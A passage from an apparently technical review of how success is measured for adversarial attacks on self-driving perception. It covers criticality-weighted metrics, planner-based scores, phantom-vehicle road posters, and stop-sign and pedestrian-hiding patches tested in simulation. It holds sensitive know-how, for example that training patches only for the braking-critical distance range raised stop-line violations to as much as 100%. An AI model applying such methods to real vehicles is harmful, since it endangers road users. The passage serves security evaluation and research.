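| Path score | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Time score | 0.96 | 0 |
| Criticality | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Criticality with R = 5 m | 1.00 | 0 |

With these limits, the person behind the fence is almost as critical as the one in the road. The path score alone causes this, because a limit of 20 metres covers the pavements on both sides of most streets. Lowering R to 5 metres reduces the criticality of the person behind the fence to 0 at this speed, but at 72 km/h the car would pass the fence after 4 seconds, so the time score and the criticality would both be 0.75. The model also doesn't account for the fence.

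In a scene that Ceccarelli and Montecchi show with the same limits, a camera-based detector missed several cars. One was very close and had a criticality of 0.98, a second had 0.89, and a third, which was within 30 metres but heading elsewhere, had 0.60. Others were far away and not approaching, and had 0. Ordinary recall counts all of these misses equally.

### Weighted precision and recall

Criticality enters the standard ratios in place of the counts:

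- weighted recall = predicted criticality of detected objects / true criticality of all real objects
- weighted precision = true criticality of detected objects / predicted criticality of all detections, including false ones

"Predicted" criticality is calculated from the detector's estimates of position and speed, while "true" criticality is calculated from the annotations. Both ratios are capped at 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi associate recall with safety and precision with reliability, by which they mean the car's ability to keep driving without needless interruptions.

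If the two pedestrians are the only objects and the detector finds one of them, ordinary recall is 50% whichever one it misses. With R at 5 metres, weighted recall is 0% if the detector misses the person in the road and 100% if it misses the person behind the fence. With R at 20 metres, the figures are 48% and 52%, so the weighting barely distinguishes between the two misses.

Using predicted criticality in the numerator can also hide a miss. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with a criticality of 0.4 and finds another with a criticality of 0.5, but places the second one too close and so predicts 0.9. Weighted recall is then 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 100%. An attack that distorts distances could hide misses in this way, so testers should use true criticality throughout when scoring attacks.

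### How nine detectors changed places

Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied the measure to nine detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. These were 3D detectors, which place boxes in space instead of on the image and estimate each object's speed. Two used cameras and seven used lidar. The comparison covered only cars, and a detection matched a car if the distance between their centres was within a set limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres.

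They tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits and ranked the detectors under each by "critical average precision", which is average precision (AP) calculated from the weighted ratios. This ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 with a distance of 4 metres. The nine APs are closer together at 4 metres (0.804 to 0.889) than at 0.5 metres (0.118 to 0.722), so a small change is enough to make two detectors swap places.

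The lidar detector REG1.6 had the highest ordinary AP at all four matching distances. The next table compares it with the runner-up, SSNREG, under several combinations of limits. Ceccarelli and Montecchi picked these combinations from those that changed the ranking most.

| Matching distance | AP: REG1.6 | AP: SSNREG | Critical AP: REG1.6 | Critical AP: SSNREG | New rank of REG1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
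| 0.5 m | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.7895 | 0.7903 | 2nd |
| 1 m | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.8769 | 0.8806 | 2nd |
| 2 m | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.8837 | 0.8912 | 4th |
| 4 m | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.9264 | 0.9293 | 3rd |

The two were nearly tied to begin with, and at 2 metres only 0.0002 separated second place from fourth. So the evidence that criticality changes which detector is best is fairly weak. At 0.5 metres, the camera detectors were far behind and stayed at the bottom under every combination.

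Critical AP is generally higher than ordinary AP because distant cars, which are harder to detect, count for less. Under attack, critical AP could fall below ordinary AP, because a patch often works best at close range, where objects are most critical. An attacker can also target a single critical pedestrian, and hiding that pedestrian would barely change the AP over a whole dataset.

### Comparing the planned motion

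Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the planned motion changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, call their version planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner is a neural network that gives a probability for each place the car might be at each moment over the next few seconds. For a detector A at time t,

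PKL(A) = Σ D_KL( p(x at t + Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at t + Δ | objects detected by A) )

Here x is the car's position, and the sum runs over the future moments t + Δ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Perfect detection gives a PKL of 0. For a simplified example, consider one future moment with two possible positions. With the pedestrian in the lane detected, suppose the planner gives stopping a probability of 90% and continuing 10%. If the detector misses that pedestrian, the probabilities become 10% and 90%. The PKL is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Missing the pedestrian behind the fence should leave the plan unchanged, giving a PKL of about 0, and nobody has to choose how close to the car's path an object must be to count.

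Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), half of which is mAP and half the accuracy of the matched boxes. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse the closer or faster the deleted vehicles were, while NDS stayed roughly the same. They also deleted objects one at a time, and the ones that mattered most to the plan weren't always the nearest.

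They then showed online workers pairs of flawed detections for 75 scenes on which the two metrics disagreed, and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the worker's choice matched PKL's ranking. This is decent evidence that PKL is closer to human judgement than NDS is, though Philion and colleagues doubt that all the workers understood the task.

### What a planner-based score inherits

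Faults in the planner also affect the score. If the planner hasn't learned to stop for people at crossings, for example, hiding a pedestrian there doesn't change the plan, and the PKL is 0. Philion and colleagues trained their planner to imitate 1.2 million recorded vehicle movements, and its most likely predicted position was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. They claim only that the planner is good enough to rank errors sensibly.

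*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that the score may vary drastically between planners and that its size is hard to interpret. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which also proposes a planner-based measure, accepts the first point and advises comparing only scores from the same planner. This is less of a problem for a tester who has access to the vehicle's own planner, because the test should measure the effect on that vehicle.

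PKL also measures how much the plan changes, regardless of whether the change is dangerous. In the example, missing the pedestrian lowered the planner's probability of stopping from 90% to 10%. A phantom object in an empty lane could raise it from 10% to 90%, and the PKL would again be 1.76, although hitting someone is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

It is unclear how much any of this changes the ranking of detectors in practice. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found it "somewhat correlated" with mAP, but the two metrics responded differently to dense traffic, the car's speed, bends and junctions.

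PKL can also be used to check the criticality model. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi removed detections with low predicted criticality before they reached the planner. Combined with the usual confidence threshold, this improved the planned paths as measured by PKL, which suggests that the discarded objects mattered little. However, if a car filtered its detections this way, an attacker might be able to get a pedestrian's detection discarded just by making the pedestrian seem far away or stationary.

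### Boxes that are too small or too far away

Many attacks leave a box on the object but shift or shrink it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, set two requirements for a safe box. It must cover the whole object as seen from the car, and it must not be farther away than the object. In Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, the resulting score is called USC, for "uncompromising spatial constraints":

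USC = share of the object's visible area that the box covers × distance ratio

The distance ratio compares three points on the side facing the car: the closest corner and the outermost visible corners to the left and right. For each point, it takes the true distance divided by the predicted distance, limited to 1, and then combines the three by geometric mean. (Liao and colleagues print "max" in this formula where their own description requires "min".)

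Suppose a box covers 90% of a truck and is 10% too far away at all three points. Its USC is 0.9 × (1 / 1.1), or 0.82. If the box is 10% too close instead, the distance ratio is 1 and the USC is 0.90. IoU falls equally in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

USC also differs from Cao and colleagues' PASR criterion on partial boxes. Under PASR, a box covering only the top 40% of a pedestrian counts as a detection, so the attack fails, but the box's USC is at most 0.40.

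Liao and colleagues ran simulated drives with different detectors and compared these scores with each detector's collision rate. The absolute correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS, 0.81 for the average USC and 0.93 for the mean of NDS and USC. USC alone was hardly better than NDS, but combining them gave a stronger correlation. These detectors made ordinary errors, and the correlation might not hold when an attacker chooses the errors.

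They also trained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans a path, with a loss function that gives extra weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, even though its detection score (NDS) fell by about one point. A model can therefore plan more safely while scoring lower on detection.

USC has several blind spots as a success criterion for attacks:

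- It applies only to objects that have a matching box. NDS covers missed objects in the combined score, but it would count the two pedestrians from the beginning equally.
- An oversized box, or one just in front of the car, can get full marks even though it would stop the car. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using accuracy measures as well.
- It ignores the class, so a well-placed box labelled "bench" on a pedestrian is perfectly safe. Liao and colleagues argue that a car should avoid hitting anything, but a car also needs the class to predict whether the object will move.

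### Where a phantom does harm

A false object's position matters at least as much as a real object's. Philion and colleagues placed 1-by-1-metre false objects on a grid around the car and calculated the PKL for each. The most harmful positions were mostly on the car's most likely path. In the worst moment they found for a leading detector of the time, a false vehicle appeared right in front of the car, and the planner's predicted action changed from continuing to stopping. In one of the best moments, the detector reported several nonexistent people, but they made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

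*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvRoad, an attack that uses posters lying flat on the road to make camera-based 3D detectors report phantom vehicles at chosen places. Drivers are unlikely to notice the posters because they resemble the road surface.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues digitally added 2-by-4-metre posters to nuScenes images, 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car and within 5 degrees of its heading. They used two places in each of 1,000 frames, for 2,000 attempts. An attempt succeeded if any detection with a confidence above 0.1 was centred within a set distance of the poster's centre. They ignored the box's size and orientation, reasoning that a false obstacle near the poster is dangerous anyway.

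The table shows how the success rate depends on that distance for the ResNet50 version of BEVDet, one of three detectors tested.

| What is on the road | Within 2 m | Within 1.5 m | Within 1 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Random pattern | 8.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Flat picture of a real vehicle | 30.4% | 22.8% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| AdvRoad poster | 62.6% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 23.3% |

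The same posters' success rate falls by almost two thirds from the loosest limit to the strictest. The first row shows how often a detection of something else is close enough to count by chance. The third row is a useful baseline because on another detector, BEVDet4D with ResNet50, an ordinary picture of a vehicle reached 45.1% within 2 metres and AdvRoad only 49.1%.

A single distance limit ignores direction, which affects whether a phantom car blocks the lane. If a phantom car 2 metres wide appears 2 metres farther along the lane than the poster, it is still in the way. If it appears 2 metres to the side, it occupies the space from 1 to 3 metres off the centreline, and a car 1.8 metres wide could just pass it. Separate limits for the two directions would fix this. The published rates also seem to pool posters in front of the car with posters behind it, where a phantom would not require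 braking.

Wang and colleagues say that a vehicle that suddenly appears within 10 metres can trigger emergency braking, but in their main experiments they measure only detections. They also note that a driving system will probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames, yet they count each frame separately when calculating their success rate. At 36 km/h, a car covers the stretch from 10 to 7 metres in 0.3 seconds, though the phantom vehicle would last longer in slow traffic.

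They also tested a printed poster, using a detector they had trained for their own camera and surroundings. The poster succeeded in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). So the attack can work outside a computer, but its success rate varies widely with the conditions.

### Which measures have been used on attacks

Most of these measures come from research on ordinary detector errors.

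| Measure | What makes an error important | Errors it has scored |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality-weighted precision and recall | The object's distance, path and time to the closest point | Ordinary errors |
| PKL | A change in the planned motion | Ordinary errors and random noise |
| USC | A box that leaves part of the object uncovered or is too far away | Ordinary errors |
| Collision rate in *EMPERROR* | A planned path that hits something | Chosen errors in the planner's input |
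| Distance from the poster in Wang and colleagues | A false vehicle at the intended place | Attacks on the camera image |

*EMPERROR* (2024) trains a model to imitate a detector's typical errors, then searches for plausible errors that lead to dangerous plans. It measures how often the planned path hits another object within 3 seconds, and the search raised this rate by up to 85%. Many of the dangerous plans involved sudden braking or acceleration in stationary traffic. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) constructs harmful detector errors for two planners in five urban and highway scenarios. Both papers identify errors an attacker would want to cause, but they put those errors directly into the planner's input, so they don't show that a patch could produce them.

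### A success rate weighted by criticality

No attack study seems to have weighted its success rate by criticality, though one may exist. The score below is therefore a construction. It changes Chow and colleagues' vanishing rate so that each object counts in proportion to its true criticality:

weighted vanishing rate = criticality of the objects that the attack hides / criticality of all objects detected before the attack

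Suppose a detector finds ten pedestrians before the attack. Two are in the car's path and have a criticality of 1 each, and eight are on distant pavements and have a criticality of 0.1 each. One attack hides the eight distant pedestrians, and another hides the two in the car's path.

| | Hides the eight distant people | Hides the two in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vanishing rate | 80% | 20% |
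| Weighted vanishing rate | 0.8 / 2.8 = 29% | 2 / 2.8 = 71% |
| Vanishing rate for objects with a criticality of at least 0.9 | 0% | 100% |

The last row is easier to interpret, and it prevents many trivial misses from adding up to a serious one. But it needs a cut-off, which the tester should fix in advance along with D, R and T.

For phantoms, the simplest equivalent measure is the average criticality added per attempt. The original formula works badly here because a single high score is enough to make an object critical. A stricter alternative, also constructed for this report, multiplies the path score by the time score. This table compares the two formulas for stationary phantoms and a car moving at 36 km/h, with D = 30 m, R = 5 m and T = 8 s.

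| Object | Original criticality | Path score × time score |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom 15 m ahead, in the car's path | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phantom 15 m ahead, 6 m to the side | 0.99 | 0 |
| Phantom 8 m behind the car | 0.93 | 0 |
| Real car 10 m ahead, driving at the same speed | 0.89 | 0 |

The product separates the phantom in the lane from the two phantoms that should have no effect. It fails in the last row, where a real car stays at a constant distance. Under the model's assumptions that car never gets closer, but missing it could be fatal if it brakes. The original formula avoids this failure by including the distance score, so it seems reasonable to use that formula for missed objects and the product for phantoms.

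Either version needs data that many patch tests lack. If an object's speed is unknown, Ceccarelli and Montecchi set its path and time scores to 1, which makes its criticality 1, the maximum. Every pedestrian in a set of still photographs such as INRIA would therefore get the same weight, and the weighted rate would equal the ordinary one. A tester would need recordings from a moving vehicle, such as those in nuScenes, that include the position and speed of every object.

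## Does fooling the detector make the vehicle crash or break a traffic rule?

A car approaching a stop sign records it in dozens of camera frames and only has to detect it in enough of them, early enough to stop. Criticality and planner-based scores are computed for one moment at a time, so they can't show whether a series of errors ends in a violation. A system-level criterion tests for this by counting the attack as successful if the vehicle crosses the stop line without stopping or hits someone.

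### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that an altered stop sign would fool a moving camera only over a small range of distances. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to standing a few metres from a full-size sign. From 0.5 metres, a YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by one of the attacks. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of those altered by the same attack.

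The attack had almost no effect at the longer distance, but the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs there, so there were few detections left to suppress. Attacks can also work better from farther away. One attack that produced coarser patterns worked better against a classifier from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

Lu and colleagues then fixed a camera to a car's windscreen and drove towards a real stop sign covered with printed versions. In one drive, the detector labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and got the rest right. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames. Under that rule, an attack has to fool the detector in most of the frames before the car runs out of room to stop.

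But they had designed each attack for a single image, and they asked whether one pattern could work from many views. Five months later, largely the same researchers answered this question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They designed three patterns using frames from videos filmed while approaching stop signs. All three reliably fooled the detector when pasted into new videos. When the patterns were printed as signs and filmed from a passing car, two fooled it only occasionally. The third and most extreme pattern hid the sign throughout the sequence shown in the paper, although the researchers caution that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

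*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software, describes the July 2017 claim as an early belief that later work overturned, citing two 2018 papers that demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. Those attacks answered the claim about distance but left the majority vote untested, because nobody had shown that a car would drive past the sign. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reported that object tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully designed ones still succeed.

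### Few studies test the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that only 25.4% of the attacks and defences had any system-level test. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. In two neighbouring fields, it was 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech recognition. They also cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack on the detector alone could succeed in up to 98% of frames and still not affect the tracker.

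They ran their own test of three stop-sign attacks: ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. A simulated car approached the sign under 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 mph), lighting and weather. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB hid it in every frame of their best 50 consecutive frames. That measure favours the attacker because it ignores all other frames.

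RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did only at 10 mph. The attacks otherwise failed because the detector had already found the stop sign from further away, and the tracker kept it after the detections stopped. A slower car spends more frames in the last few metres, which gave the tracker time to drop the sign.

The survey also separates three outcomes that a single violation rate would combine: whether the car stops at all, whether it crosses the line, and how far past the line it goes. A car that stops 30 centimetres past the line and a car that drives straight through both violate the rule, but the second is far more dangerous.

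### From a printed sign to the stop line

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test. Several of these researchers also worked on the survey by Shen and colleagues, so the two tests don't independently confirm each other. A different group developed the AdvRoad posters.

They chose the most effective published stop-sign attack for each of four detectors, and added a second one for YOLOv3. The attacks were RP2, SIB and a newer one called FTE, and they date from 2018 to 2022. The test had four steps:

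- Wang and colleagues printed the signs at full size, put them at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 metres down to 4.
- They divided this stretch into nine distance bands, ran the detectors on at least 400 frames per band, and recorded how often each detector found the sign.
- In a driving simulator, they deleted detections at random to match those rates. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in a band, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.
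- The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner and a controller. When the car braked, it changed its distance to the sign in the next frame, which made this a closed-loop test.

Each combination of attack and detector had 10 runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h). The attack succeeded if the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed with patch | Sign missed without patch | Difference (points) | Violations |
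|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 | 0 of 30 |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 | 0 of 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 | 0 of 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 | 0 of 30 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 | 0 of 30 |

The first column of percentages is the success rate that Wang and colleagues report, averaged over the nine bands. The second averages their results for the unaltered sign in the same way.

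The study reports a 71.2% attack success rate but zero violations, and most of that 71.2% has nothing to do with the attack. YOLOv2 found no unaltered signs beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine distance bands counted as almost complete successes whatever was on the sign. The patch added less than 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. Calculating *AdvScene*'s attack gain, which subtracts the misses without a patch, would have revealed the patch's small effect before anyone ran the simulator.

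### Why the car still stopped

A tracker of this kind creates a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track after R consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, sets H to 4 and R to 6. To make the car miss the sign, an attacker must either prevent four detections in a row or cause six misses in a row before the car reaches its braking distance.

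That distance follows from the speed v and the deceleration a:

braking distance = v² / (2a)

| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

In the SIB attack on YOLOv3, a car travelling at 30 mph must detect the sign by the time it is 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million, so the tracker keeps tracking the sign and the car brakes.

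Wang and colleagues define a system-critical range, the stretch of road where detecting the sign can affect whether the car stops in time. Its inner end is the minimum braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign any closer can't stop before the line. Its outer end is roughly the furthest distance at which the detector can find an unaltered sign.

A success rate measured outside this range can be very misleading. In a separate test run entirely in simulation, one version of RP2 hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but in none at 10 to 15 metres and in 1.0% at 15 to 20 metres.

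### Attacks designed for the range that matters

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks by training the patches only for distances in the system-critical range and weighting the sign's apparent sizes to match a real approach.

The second change corrects a mistake about what a camera records. For a sign of width L at distance D, seen through a lens of focal length f, the width in the image is

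s = f × L / D

The sign doubles in apparent size between 40 and 20 metres, and doubles again between 10 and 5. The first doubling takes 20 metres of driving and the second takes 5, so at constant speed the camera records four times as many frames during the first. In general, the number of frames at a given size s is proportional to 1 / s². Earlier attacks gave every size equal weight, which overweights the last few metres.

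Both changes were necessary. On average, the violation rate rose to 20% with the correct weighting alone, 28% with the restricted range alone, and about 70% with both.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
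| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% came from an extra variant of the patch, because the standard redesign caused no violations there.

When attacks were tested at several speeds, faster cars were more vulnerable, whereas Shen and colleagues found the opposite for ShapeShifter. The results are compatible because the attacks worked best at different distances. ShapeShifter worked best close to the sign, so the car had to be slow enough to stay there until the tracker stopped tracking it. The redesigned patches worked best further away, where a faster car has to respond to the sign.

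The usual detector-level success rate rose much less than the violation rate. Averaged over the three attacks, it rose from 55% to 74%. In the system-critical range, it rose from 31% to 69%, but that range includes distances of 5 to 10 metres, where a car at 25 mph can no longer stop in time by the formula above. Counting only distances of 10 metres or more, it rose from 40% to 82%.

### The pedestrian attack already worked

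In Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests, none of the representative earlier attacks had any system-level effect. Their abstract states this without limiting it to stop signs, but a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. Their redesign of the pattern raised this to 82%.

The next table compares how often each detector missed the pedestrian, as a share of frames averaged over distances from 5 to 45 metres, with the collision rate averaged over the three speeds. Both averages are calculated from figures published by Wang and colleagues.

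| Detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Collisions, original | Collisions, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 72% | 73% | 83% |
| YOLOv3 | 60% | 72% | 43% | 83% |
| YOLOv5 | 55% | 63% | 23% | 80% |

Against YOLOv2, the redesigned pattern hid the pedestrian in slightly fewer frames than the original but caused more collisions. Against YOLOv5, it raised missed frames by 7 points and more than tripled collisions. Most of the increase in missed frames came between 10 and 25 metres. The redesigned pattern did worse than the original beyond 35 metres, where missed frames hardly matter. This is the study's clearest evidence that a success rate pooled over all distances can rank two attacks wrongly.

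The collision rates deserve more caution than the stop-sign results. Wang and colleagues added the shirt patterns to the videos digitally, so the test didn't include printing or creases in the fabric. They also don't list a collision rate for a pedestrian without a pattern, so some of the collisions at 35 mph may have happened anyway because the detector found people too late.

### The same patch on a different vehicle

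The violation rate depends on the vehicle as well as the attack. Wang and colleagues tested FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. With hard braking, the original attack never caused a violation. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% under those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. Autoware.AI creates a track after 3 detections and deletes it after 5 misses. Over all six combinations, the violation rate averaged 18% for the original attack and 98% for the redesigned one.

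A car that brakes more gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the detector is weaker. At 3.4 m/s², a car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and between 35 and 40 metres YOLOv5 found even the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames. A car limited to that braking might therefore cross the line without any patch. Wang and colleagues list no violation rate for an unaltered sign under these settings, so we can't tell how many of the violations the attack caused.

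A longer tracker memory protects the car against gaps in detection. The third tracker setting in the test deletes a track only after 40 misses, which take two seconds at 20 frames per second. A car at 30 mph covers 27 metres in that time. Some production cars keep a traffic sign in memory until they have passed it.

### How much do zero violations prove?

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the one-sided 95% upper bound:

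upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 26% for the 10 runs at one speed and 9.5% for all 30 runs of one attack on one detector. So the study can't rule out that an original attack makes the car run the stop sign one time in eleven. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a violation.

Pooling all 150 runs lowers the bound to 2%. But that bound is for the average over all the attacks, detectors and speeds, and rates can vary widely between them, as they did for the redesigned attacks, which had violation rates from 10% to 100%. More runs in the same simulator also wouldn't show what would happen in rain or with a different car.

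The simulator deleted detections independently in each frame, which may matter more than the number of runs. Real misses probably cluster, because a patch that works from one position usually works from the next frame's position too. Lu and colleagues observed in 2017 that errors caused by an attack were consistent, while ordinary detector errors came at random.

Two attacks with the same per-frame success rate can affect a tracker very differently, depending on whether the missed frames are clustered. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss an object in 60% of frames, an average of 12 out of 20, and the tracker deletes a track after six misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the tracker has a 29% chance of deleting the track within those 20 frames. If all 12 misses are consecutive, it is certain to do so.

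Clustering can also help the car, because consecutive detections create a track sooner. So independent draws could overstate or understate the danger, though I'd guess they understate it whenever the car has already detected the sign and the attack has to make it drop the track. Feeding the recorded sequence of detections into the simulator, instead of one rate per band, would have avoided the problem.

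Two of the study's tables also conflict. The comparison of original and redesigned attacks includes only speeds at which the car never violated the stop line with a plain sign. That rule excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, yet the first table gives a 0% violation rate for plain signs in all three cases. The exclusions are easier to believe, because YOLOv2 found no plain signs beyond 20 metres. A car needs about that distance to stop from 35 mph, not counting the distance it travels while the tracker waits for its first few detections. The 0% rates for the remaining speeds are therefore more reliable than those for the three excluded cases.

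Two checks support the study. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2, it succeeded in 61.0% of frames, close to the 63.5% in the original paper, so a faulty reproduction doesn't explain why that attack caused no violations. Shen and colleagues compared detections in the same simulator with detections in 20 real drives past a printed ShapeShifter sign, and found an average correlation of 0.75. The result for SIB against Faster R-CNN is less convincing. SIB hid the sign only beyond 40 metres, possibly because it was designed for a different trained copy of the detector.

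No real car drove itself in either study. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the detector and list commercial systems such as Tesla's as future work.

### Losing precision without losing safety

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, mostly studied false objects, whereas Wang and colleagues studied hidden ones. They attacked DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two detectors that estimate objects' positions in space from a pair of cameras, and passed the results to a planner. In each of 600 recorded street scenes, the planner looked for a path to a goal 15 metres ahead. Their main measure, the safe driving rate, is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path that hit nothing.

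These results are for a car staying in its lane. Average precision (AP) is for objects of moderate difficulty.

| Attack | AP before | AP after | Safe driving before | Safe driving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to every pixel, DSGN | 53.0% | 14.5% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Small patch in the planned direction, Stereo R-CNN | 38.2% | 35.2% | 95.3% | 54.7% |

The first attack cut the detector's AP by almost three quarters but had no visible effect on the planned drive, while the second barely changed the AP but nearly halved the safe driving rate. Zhang and colleagues call precision and safety "decoupled".

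The position of the false objects explains most of this. The faint changes mainly created false objects at the roadside, which sharply reduce precision but don't block the lane. The patch created one in the car's intended path. When Zhang and colleagues put the patch on a different side from the planned manoeuvre, the average safe driving rate was 90.1%, slightly above the 88.1% without an attack.

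Most of the fall to 54.7% came from scenes where the planner found no path, rather than from collisions. The planner found a path in 96.4% of scenes before the attack and 57.5% afterwards, which accounts for about 39 of the 41 points lost. Among the paths it did find, the collision rate rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. A real car that finds no path would presumably brake, which can be dangerous with a lorry behind it but isn't a collision. Researchers who combine the two outcomes in one criterion should also report them separately.

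"Decoupled" is also too strong a word for the first type of attack. At its strongest setting, the attack raised the collision rate during a change to the right lane from 1.7% to 5.9% with DSGN and from 3.3% to 11.3% with Stereo R-CNN. The rate more than tripled in both cases, which made the car much less safe, even though the increases are small next to the collapse in AP. The better conclusion is that the size of the drop in AP doesn't predict how dangerous the attack is.

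The test was also open-loop. The planner made one plan from one recorded moment, with no tracker to remove a false object that appears only briefly, so the effect on a moving car could be smaller.

### Nearly perfect detection that ends in a collision

A detector can keep almost all of its precision even when its errors make the car crash. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* examines how high the detector's score can be when the car still hits another vehicle. The researchers started with errors that caused a collision in simulation, then corrected as many as they could without preventing the collision.

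In a left turn across traffic, they reduced the errors to one missed detection against 383 correct ones, with an average position error of 12 centimetres. That drive had a nuScenes detection score of 0.95 out of 1. Most of the errors they found scored better than 99% of the results that BEVFusion, the detector they modelled, achieved on real scenes.

They also tried a version of the score with a penalty for the longest unbroken run of misses, because a tracker fills in isolated misses. The search then replaced misses with small shifts in position, which could gradually pull the track away from the real vehicle. Under a criterion that counts only misses, these attacks would have been almost complete failures.

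The study also shows that a search can find collisions when random testing finds none, because random testing estimates how often ordinary errors cause a crash, while an attacker looks for the rare error that does. Before the search, the researchers tuned the vehicle's settings until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collisions in any of the five scenarios. By the formula above, 100 runs without a collision put the upper bound on a scenario's collision rate at 3%, or somewhat higher because they kept tuning until they got this result. The search still found collisions in all five scenarios.

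Such errors would probably be hard to produce with a patch, because small random changes to the harmful combinations usually prevented the collision, while the detection score stayed high. A printed pattern would have to control the detector's output to within centimetres at the right moment, and none of the physical attacks in this section came close to that precision.

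## How does a vehicle's memory of past detections change what counts as success?

The trackers in the stop-sign simulations drop a sign after a run of missed frames, but some production cars store its type and position until they have passed it. In their 2025 paper for the NDSS security conference, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues named this design spatial memorization and calculated how it changes attack success rates. Some of the same researchers had run the 2023 stop-sign simulations.

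A vanishing attack on a car that remembers past detections has to prevent detection during the whole approach, because the car needs to detect the sign only once. A fabrication attack has to work only briefly. Wang and colleagues call these "hiding" and "appearing" attacks, respectively.

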